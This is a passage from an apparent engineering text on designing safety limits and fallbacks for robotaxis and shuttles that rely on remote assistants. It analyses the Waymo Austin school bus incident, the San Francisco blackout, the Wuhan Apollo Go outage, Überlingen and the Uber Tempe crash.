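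When a remote model directs a robot, the most defensible design is to have simple on-board controllers limit the robot's speed, force and closeness to people, whatever the model commands. An AI guard can then reduce the number of harmful tasks the robot performs within those limits. The designer may be able to prove that the controllers keep the robot within the limits, but can only measure how often the guard fails, and should not use the guard's results to justify loosening the limits.

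## Weighing trust in the service against limits the machine enforces

Designers have to decide in advance whether an external service or an on-board limit prevails when the two conflict, because the machine may have only seconds to apply the rule. If the service can override the limit, its mistakes can hurt people, but if it can't, the machine may stay stuck when a person could have freed it.

### The school bus in Austin

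At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs) were extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

America's National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. There was no collision.

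This was a wrong-answer failure, which no timing check could have caught. A collision check might not have helped either, because the lane was clear. The law protects a child who may be about to step out, so it requires drivers to stop before anyone is in their path. The vehicle had delegated the question of whether the law applied, which depended on the bus's signals.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". It also hasn't established what the vehicle would have done without an answer, which matters because Waymo says its vehicles sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed.

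Other Waymo vehicles had passed school buses because of an on-board fault, which Waymo described in a filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in autumn 2025, it sometimes classified a Waymo vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the vehicle on to get it out of the way. In November Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

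NHTSA is now examining whether the November fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it identified happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

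The NTSB's investigation was still open in November 2026. It also covers an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

#### Who the assistants are and who checks them

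In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026) replied that its trucks should stay safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They respond to requests rather than watch particular vehicles. Each request goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type, and the exchange usually takes seconds. Waymo logs every exchange, reviews a sample, and suspends assistants who make mistakes until they have retrained. It measures assistants' accuracy and speed, which could encourage hasty answers if managers gave speed too much weight.

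The German testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited this programme in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors watched operations for several days and confirmed that the company followed an industry consortium's best practice for remote assistance. The Austin error happened about two months after Waymo published this result. The audit still has some value, but the auditors checked whether Waymo had sound procedures and followed them, not how often its assistants are wrong.

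Outsiders can't estimate that error rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, and that no federal standards govern the work. Every company also assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, and raises the question of whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence played a part. The NTSB's account rules out an overseas assistant. Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds each way, which is too short to explain the error by itself.

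### Ways of trusting a delegate

Certification works best for a function that is precisely specified and seldom changes, such as the factory control and aircraft guidance described earlier. An assistant's judgement is harder to certify. An auditor can examine the training, screens and staffing, but the next assistant may be tired or never have seen a similar scene.

A supplier contract gives the operator influence over the service between audits. The most useful terms are advance notice of changes to software or training, access to the logs, prompt reports of mistakes, and permission to test the service without warning. Requiring compensation for failures may make a supplier more careful, but the supplier pays only after someone has been hurt.

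The service levels in a contract for remote assistance should set measurable targets for availability, the age of the pictures that assistants judge, their reply time and the share of their answers that are dangerously wrong. The operator can measure that share by mixing test scenes with known answers into the real requests. Assistants would have to answer about 3,000 test scenes without a dangerous error to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong.

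An overall error target can hide frequent mistakes in a rare type of scene. If school buses appear in one request in 100 and assistants get a tenth of those wrong, those mistakes add only one wrong answer per 1,000 requests (illustrative figures). The contract should therefore set a separate target for each type of scene in which a mistake could kill someone.

#### Safety certificates that machines exchange while running

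Audits and contracts are too slow to account for a camera that failed a minute ago. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) proposed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which systems from different makers can exchange and evaluate when they connect. One use is in farming, where a tractor may let an attached implement control its speed.

A ConSert has four parts:

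1. Guarantees state what the service promises and at what integrity level. There are usually several, from strong to weak.
2. Demands state what the service needs other systems to guarantee.
3. Run-time evidence consists of facts that the system can check while operating, such as whether a sensor has passed its self-test.
4. Logical rules specify which demands and evidence each guarantee requires.

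Engineers write these parts and an assessor approves them in advance. While running, the systems only determine which approved guarantees currently hold, starting with the services that depend on no others.

ConSerts could help the shuttle most with its map service, since the shuttle often can't check a temporary speed limit itself. These conditions are illustrative:

| What the map service can guarantee | Conditions | What the shuttle does |
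|---|---|---|
| The list of temporary limits is complete now | The road authority guarantees its own records, and the service has compared its list with them in the last 10 minutes | Drives at the listed limit |
| The list was complete this morning | The service made the same comparison before the first trip | Drives at no more than 30 km/h wherever roadworks are possible |
| Nothing | None | Leaves the route at the next safe stopping place |

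A ConSert's weak point is its run-time evidence. On the Cambrian Coast line, a ConSert that relied on the programs' connection messages would have kept guaranteeing the speed limits after the failure. The map service should instead read back the limits it is actually sending.

The service also reports much of the evidence about itself, so an intruder who controls it can falsely report that every condition holds. So although ConSerts let a machine adjust its trust to current conditions, they don't replace an on-board limit.

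### Limits the machine enforces

A limit enforced by the machine applies whatever commands the external service sends. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its remote operators can drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the vehicle then allows them at most 10 mph (16 km/h). It also checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training as of February 2026. Such limits can't prevent a remote driver's errors of judgement, but they reduce the speed at which the vehicle could hit someone.

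A fixed limit can also restrict where or when a machine operates. The Austin Independent School District demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). A vehicle would need only a clock to enforce this limit, which would have prevented the 7:55 a.m. incident on 12 January.

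The limit would have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day, including the busiest times. Waymo says its vehicles have 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. If that holds for Austin, replacing the vehicles with human drivers for eight hours a day might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Koopman suggests the narrower options of putting safety drivers in the vehicles during those hours or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from buses.

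#### Limits that widen with evidence

A designer can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. Regulators already do this for whole fleets. The robotaxi company Zoox may initially deploy at most 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years while it works to prove they are safe (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

Limits should also tighten when the evidence gets worse. When Waymo found that its software might enter closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also tightened its weather limits after finding that its vehicles might drive into floodwater, according to another NHTSA notice. These temporary limits resemble the one Austin's schools requested.

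It is hard to know how long evidence remains valid. In the school bus recall, the features that made vehicles move out of the way had existed for some time, but the problem appeared only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Millions of miles with the earlier version were therefore poor evidence about how the new one would treat school buses. After an update that could affect a hazard, the limit for that hazard should return to its earlier, stricter value until new tests support relaxing it.

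The external service must not be able to widen the limits placed on it, just as a doer must not be able to override its checker. The shuttle should accept a wider limit only in a signed update that people outside the service have reviewed, but it can accept a tighter one from the edge server at any time.

### One-sided authority

Under one-sided authority, the delegate may make the machine more cautious but not less. For speed, the machine follows whichever limit is lower:

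speed limit in force = min(on-board limit, delegate's limit).

For permission to move, both have to agree:

the machine may move only if its own check permits it and the delegate permits it.

The main advantage is that a wrong answer from the service can't override the machine's own checks. An intruder in the shuttles' map service could slow every shuttle to walking pace, but couldn't make one exceed its on-board speed limit. The service is still useful because it can warn of roadworks or an accident that a shuttle's own sensors can't detect.

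In Austin, this rule would have kept the Waymo stationary if its own software had treated the bus's signals as possibly active. The assistant could have replied "yes, stay", but after a "No" the vehicle would still have waited until its cameras detected that the signals were off or the bus had left. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that any need to move can wait until then.

The rule would not have prevented the incidents behind the recall, because on-board software made those decisions without needing an assistant's permission. One-sided authority protects a machine from its delegate's mistakes but not from its own.

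#### What the rule takes away

One-sided authority also prevents an assistant from freeing a machine that has stopped for no good reason. An on-board detector might mistake an advertisement for a stop sign, or a school bus might have broken down with its stop arm out. The vehicle would then wait until somebody came to move it.

Waiting can itself be dangerous. After a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in the traffic lane. An assistant called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and drove the vehicle away, according to Axios's *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions at least six similar cases in which first responders had to intervene.

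The ambulance case supports giving assistants more power to move a vehicle, but also suggests that this power may not work when people need it most. A manual control that police can use without help would be a better safeguard in such an emergency.

The rule also assumes that "more cautious" has a clear meaning. A lower speed is usually more cautious, but stopping on a level crossing is not. For each command, the designer has to specify which change is safer and when that no longer holds. For example, the shuttle could accept an order to stop from its assistant at any time, but clear any junction or level crossing before stopping.

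### Asking for a second confirmation

One compromise is to let a delegate relax an on-board restriction only if a second source agrees. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo's software can already request clarification or reject the guidance when an assistant's answer doesn't match what the vehicle detects. The NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin incident mentions only one question and one answer.

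Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 shuttles stop because they have detected what may be a school bus with active signals. The signals are active in 900 cases, and the detector is wrong in the other 100. Each assistant gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. When the first assistant wrongly releases a shuttle, there is a 10 per cent chance that the cause, such as a blurred picture, also misleads the second.

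| Rule | Shuttles that pass an active school bus | Shuttles that stay stopped without reason |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant can release the shuttle | 9 | 1 |
| No assistant can release it | 0 | 100 |
| Two assistants have to agree | About 1 | About 2 |

With these figures, the second confirmation prevents about eight of the nine dangerous errors and still frees nearly all the shuttles that stopped by mistake. But the benefit depends on whether the two assistants make errors for the same reasons. If the second assistant repeated half of the first one's mistakes, four or five shuttles would pass an active bus.

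Designers can make shared mistakes less likely by having the second assistant judge a new picture, preferably from another camera, without knowing the first answer. The wording of the question also matters. The Austin prompt asked both whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "no" could mean that either was false. Separate questions would show which fact the assistant disputed, and the shuttle could compare that answer with its own detections.

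A second confirmation takes time and staff. If the shuttle requests one only when an answer would override its own evidence, the extra work should be small on an ordinary day. It could be much larger in an event like the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo vehicles were requesting confirmation at dark traffic lights. In such an event, the shuttle should stay stopped rather than accept a single answer.

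The second source can also be an electronic signal rather than a person. School Bus Fleet describes a product from HAAS Alert that lets school buses warn approaching drivers electronically. A robotaxi could use the same signal under one-sided authority, so that a warning would keep it stopped but the absence of one would not permit it to pass. A bus with a broken transmitter would then be no less safe than it is now.

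### How other designs settle disagreements

#### Überlingen: the on-board device prevails

Changing Lanes compares remote assistants to air traffic controllers. In aviation, it took a collision to settle what pilots should do when a controller and an on-board safety device give conflicting instructions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on each aircraft advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS advice,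 killing all 71 people on both aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for following the controller instead of TCAS. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the international rules and the manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

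The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) clarified its procedures in 2003. Pilots must follow TCAS advice even if a controller tells them something different, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advice. Once a pilot reports that they are following the advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

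There are good reasons to give TCAS priority. It measures the distance to the other aircraft about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. The devices on the two aircraft also coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. This works only if neither crew moves against the advice, so letting each pilot decide whether to follow it can be worse than having no advice.

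One-sided authority could not have settled this disagreement, because neither climbing nor descending is always the more cautious choice. Such cases need a fixed order of priority that everyone knows beforehand. The remote party also has to know when the on-board device has taken over. The Zurich controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and he repeated his instruction to descend. A shuttle that rejects its assistant's advice should therefore report this immediately, so that the assistant doesn't repeat the instruction.

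#### DJI: a warning replaces the limit

The Chinese drone maker DJI, by contrast, has loosened the limits built into its drones. For more than a decade, the drones used satellite positioning and stored maps to enforce no-fly zones around places such as airports. Users could unlock some zones themselves, but the most restricted ones required DJI's approval. In January 2025 the company replaced these restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

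DJI explained that it had introduced the limits voluntarily, when regulators had few rules for small drones. American drones now have to broadcast their identity, which helps the authorities find pilots who break the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds the pilot responsible and does not require drones to enforce no-fly zones. DJI's old zones also didn't always match the official ones, so they could delay pilots who had permission to fly, including emergency services.

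Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, criticised the change, arguing that automatic limits had contributed significantly to aviation safety and that their removal mattered most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI replied that it had found no evidence of increased risk in Europe. That is weak evidence, because collisions between drones and aircraft are so rare that a modest increase could take years to show.

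Days before the American announcement, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The drone pilot's lawyers said he had relied on its no-fly feature and that the feature had failed. If so, the case shows a need for enforcement but also a drawback, because people may stop checking for themselves when they expect the machine to stop them.

DJI's reasons don't apply well to a driverless shuttle. A warning is useful only if a responsible person receives it in time and can act on it. A drone pilot is holding the controls, whereas the shuttle has no driver and its remote assistant may be looking at another vehicle. The complaint about outdated zones does apply, and is a good reason to keep enforced limits accurate and give authorised people a quick way to change them.

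#### Tempe: two on-board systems that could both brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The crash involved no remote service, but Uber's engineers had faced the same question of which system should take priority.

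The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives two technical reasons. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two might have interfered with each other. The car's brake controller also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Uber had also set its own software to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the danger or the safety driver took over. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard.

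Each decision addressed a real problem, but together they left the safety driver as the only backstop, and she was looking at her phone. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, compared with about 39 mph (63 km/h) in the actual crash. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and a simulation can't reproduce every detail of the road, but the difference is large. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and found a way to keep Volvo's system active during automated driving.

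One-sided authority would have suited this disagreement because emergency braking can only slow the car, so the brake controller could have applied whichever command was stronger. False alarms would still have caused some unnecessary braking, with a risk of being hit from behind. Engineers can reduce that risk by improving the detector or lowering the car's speed. If they switch a backstop off because it conflicts with another system, they have to show that something else can do the backstop's job in the time available.

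### Rules for the shuttle

The shuttle needs different rules for different reasons to stop, because the harm from moving too soon and the harm from waiting both vary greatly with the reason. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | What can release or move the shuttle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An object it can't classify lies in its lane | One assistant, at no more than 5 km/h | The shuttle's own sensors can still stop it within 75 centimetres |
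| A school bus may have active signals | Its own detection that the signals are off | The wait is usually short, and a mistake could kill a child |
| The same signals still appear active after three minutes | Two assistants who agree on new pictures, at no more than 5 km/h | The detector may be wrong, or the bus may have broken down |
| Level-crossing lights appear to be stuck | Staff at the crossing, after the railway confirms that no train is coming | Driving slowly gives no protection from a train |
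| The shuttle is blocking an ambulance | One assistant, or a police officer using a manual control | Waiting may cost a life, and people at the scene can judge the danger |

On-board limits still apply in every row. An assistant who lets the shuttle pass an object can't make it drive over a person its sensors have detected, and German law would forbid that anyway. A safety filter can enforce the speed cap.

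The three-minute limit reflects a judgement about how long a school bus normally waits and how much harm a stopped shuttle causes on that road. The operator could shorten it if records show that the detector is often wrong, but shouldn't do so just because assistants rarely make mistakes, since their record may include very few school buses.

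## Choosing what the machine does when it stops relying on the service

The rules for releasing a stopped shuttle assume that it has stopped in an acceptable place. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, robotaxis stopped at junctions and in fast lanes, where they became a hazard. A designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each place on the route as well as for each kind of failure.

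### Five fallbacks for a road vehicle

The table starts with the fallback that requires the most ability.

| Fallback | Sensors | Computing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on board | Everything that normal driving on that road requires | A complete planner, running or ready to start | Enough to finish the trip |
| Continue at a lower speed or in a smaller area | Enough range to stop within the distance the vehicle can see | A planner for the easier conditions only | Enough to finish the trip or return to the depot |
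| Pull over | A view ahead, beside and behind | A simple planner and a stored map of stopping places | Enough for a few minutes of driving |
| Stop in lane | Speed and lane position, and preferably the distance to anything ahead | A short program that brakes and steers | Enough for several seconds of braking and steering, then hazard lights |
| Cut power | None | None | None, if the brakes apply themselves |

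A lower speed lets the designer use a weaker planner and shorter-range sensors. At 15 km/h, the shuttle needs about 4 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during a 0.3-second reaction time (illustrative figures). Limiting where the shuttle drives can have the same effect. If it loses the feed from the roadside cameras at a blind junction, it could keep serving the straight part of its route and turn back before the junction.

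Pulling over takes time and requires working sensors. If the nearest lay-by is 300 metres ahead, the shuttle needs 72 seconds to reach it at 15 km/h. As it moves towards the kerb, it also has to detect any cyclist coming up on the inside, so a shuttle that has lost its rear scanner can't pull over safely, even though it can still drive forward.

Cutting the power stops a machine only if its brakes then engage automatically. A car that loses power keeps rolling, but train brakes engage when they lose air pressure, and many robot arms have brakes that springs engage when the power is cut.

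While everything still works, the vehicle should keep checking which of these fallbacks it could carry out from where it is. It should not enter a tunnel or a fast road if its only remaining fallback is to stop in lane. A less capable fallback is sometimes safer. For example, if the fault may have corrupted the vehicle's own perception, braking at once is safer than driving 300 metres to a lay-by.

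### Where stopping is dangerous

The safety of a vehicle stopped on a fast road depends on the drivers behind it. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared (illustrative figures). The driver needs 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 97 metres from 100 km/h. If a robotaxi has stopped 60 metres beyond the point where it comes into view, a driver travelling at 50 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 100 km/h hits it at about 82 km/h.

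An aeroplane can't stop in the air. A multicopter drone can hover, but if it cuts its power at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground about three seconds later at over 100 km/h. Hovering also uses energy the drone may need for a better option, such as flying home. A drone that is 3 kilometres from home and flies at 10 metres per second needs five minutes to get back. If it has eight minutes of battery left and hovers for more than three, it can't get home and has to land wherever it is.

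An emergency stop that cuts the power works well for a fixed arm but is dangerous for a two-legged robot, which would fall over and could land on someone. The robot's motors, balance sensors and control program need to keep working until it has sat or knelt down.

A vehicle uses energy even while it waits. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo robotaxis apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road in a traffic jam after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026. Staff and firefighters took several hours to clear them. If the shuttle's computers, sensors and heating draw 3 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), two hours of waiting use 6 kilowatt-hours. The shuttle should leave for a stopping place while it still has more charge than it needs to get there.

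### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the car then waits until someone answers.

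The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They could clearly handle such junctions in most cases. But Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings involved a request for help, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the arrangement failed.

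#### How many cars stalled

SFCTA (2026), an account of a public hearing by the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure is almost certainly the number of stops, because Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's filing reports that 829 of them were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car.

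Some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals, since the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage, although some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

#### What the stops did to the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency-services hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.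 Firefighters heading to the burning substation had already had to move a third car themselves.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. These figures probably understate the problem, because staff had more urgent work than recording it. The city also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

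#### Why the cars waited

Experts who spoke to Axios at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might instead have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many. Waymo attributed the problem to a backlog of requests, which fits Smith's second suggestion. Koopman reached a similar view in Fortune (2025), calling the incident an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

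The same event overloaded the assistants the cars relied on for help and the hotline the city used to get the cars moved, so both slowed down at the same time.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. At the hearing, the company described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it has per assistant, or when it would increase its capacity.

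Marking the region is the most useful of these changes because it reduces the demand itself. It also removes a check that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Outsiders can't tell how much removing the check reduces safety without knowing how often an assistant's answer had kept a car from making a mistake. The mark is also a delegated input, so it should expire, and cars should still treat any lit signal as working.

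### How a small staff becomes a large queue

The average number of busy assistants is

number of vehicles × handling time / time between requests from each vehicle.

If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds (illustrative figures), the requests occupy about 4 assistants (1,000 × 30 / 7,200). If a blackout makes each vehicle ask every five minutes, they occupy 100 (1,000 × 30 / 300).

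The operator needs more than four assistants even on an ordinary day, because requests don't arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and widely varying handling times), 62 per cent of vehicles would have to wait if there were five assistants, and the average wait over all requests would be 22 seconds. With seven assistants, 16 per cent would wait and the average would be under 2 seconds. Seven are therefore plenty on most days, and a manager who looks only at normal waiting times has no reason to hire more.

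During the blackout, the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting vehicle doesn't reach another dark signal. Most of the fleet may be standing still by then. The next table assumes that each vehicle drives for five minutes between getting an answer and making its next request.

| Assistants on duty | Requests answered per minute | Vehicles stopped at any moment | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
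| 10 | 20 | 900 | 45 minutes |
| 23 | 46 | 770 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | About 180 | About 90 | About 30 seconds |

The row with 23 assistants uses Waymo's ratio of about one assistant per 43 vehicles. It isn't an estimate of what happened in San Francisco, where the request rate is unknown and assistants who normally serve other cities could help.

The queue also grows quickly. With ten assistants, more than half the fleet would be standing still after five minutes. An operator who needs an hour to notice the surge and suspend the service will act long after stopped vehicles have filled the streets. Calling in more staff would also be too slow, so the vehicles need their own rule for what to do when nobody answers.

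### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The San Francisco cars could still drive but were waiting for permission. In Wuhan, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped while driving, and the cause is still not public.

#### What the police and Baidu confirmed

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next morning, police said a system failure was the likely cause and reported no injuries.

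The number of cars is less certain. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) traces the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video from the news outlet The Paper, while AP attributes "more than 100" to the police statement itself. About 100 is a reasonable figure, but nobody has published an exact count.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended service across the city. Almost four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

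#### What press accounts add

Some robotaxis stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, and other vehicles hit several of them, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare get out into the traffic. The longest wait was nearly two hours. Passengers reported that the emergency buttons didn't work and that the customer hotlines were busy.

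A widespread explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. A commentary on the news site 凤凰网 presents this as fact, but the evidence is indirect. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger heard an automated message in the car giving a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once.

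Zhu's argument is sensible, but a faulty software update or an expired security certificate could also stop 100 cars at once. Designers can learn from Wuhan what happens when a fleet stops in traffic, but they cannot tell what caused the stop until Baidu publishes its findings.

#### The permit freeze

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to other cities. The freeze also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had kept running. Regulators told local governments to conduct safety reviews, which they completed in late June. Permits then gradually resumed in some cities, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

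Baidu's service returned more slowly in Wuhan than elsewhere. By late June it was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). In early August, 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again hail its cars in three Wuhan districts. The recovery seems to have been limited, since in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026), published in late November, local officials say the cars are being road-tested in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

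### Did stopping prevent something worse?

The news site FintecDaily reports that an industry insider defended the Wuhan cars in The Paper, saying that they had probably run into something unexpected and that stopping was a deliberate strategy to keep people safe. A similar argument applies in San Francisco, where a car that waits at a dark junction can't drive into crossing traffic.

The defence is strong if the alternative is a car that keeps driving when it cannot detect what is around it. At 80 km/h, such a car could kill someone within seconds, while other drivers have a chance to avoid a stopped car with its hazard lights on. If the failure in Wuhan had disabled the cars' own perception or planning, braking in lane may have been the best available option.

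If the cars lost only their connection, their cameras, computers and brakes still worked, and they could have pulled over. Zhu thinks they ideally should have. The passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, which suggests that at least this car had not broken down completely. This is a single account, and it doesn't establish who or what moved the car.

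The absence of injuries only weakly supports the defence. Even if the 100 stops had been independent, zero injuries would be consistent with a true injury rate of up to about 3 per 100 stops, at 95 per cent confidence. The injury count also leaves out harm to people elsewhere, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance in San Francisco.

Whether the car should pull over or stop in its lane depends on how long it will stand there, because the risk of pulling over ends when the car reaches the kerb, while the cumulative risk of waiting in lane keeps growing. Suppose, for illustration, that pulling over without the service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision, and that standing in lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour. Pulling over is then safer if the wait would exceed six minutes. Stopping in lane is therefore much harder to justify when a whole fleet stops and recovery crews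 need hours than when one car stops and help is close by.

For four years, Smith has pushed for SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, to set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal-risk condition. He argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. This is persuasive for a car that stops to wait for assistance, since it relies on a person to get it out of danger, as a Level 3 car does. But ruling out every stop in a lane would go too far, because a car with failed steering may have no other choice.

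### Three rules for the fallback

#### Give every request a deadline and a default action

The Waymo cars had no limit on how long they would wait for an answer. Each request should have a deadline, and the designer should decide in advance what the vehicle does if no answer arrives by then. The default can be to proceed only if the vehicle's own checks are enough without an answer. The vehicle could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and take its turn, but it has to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals.

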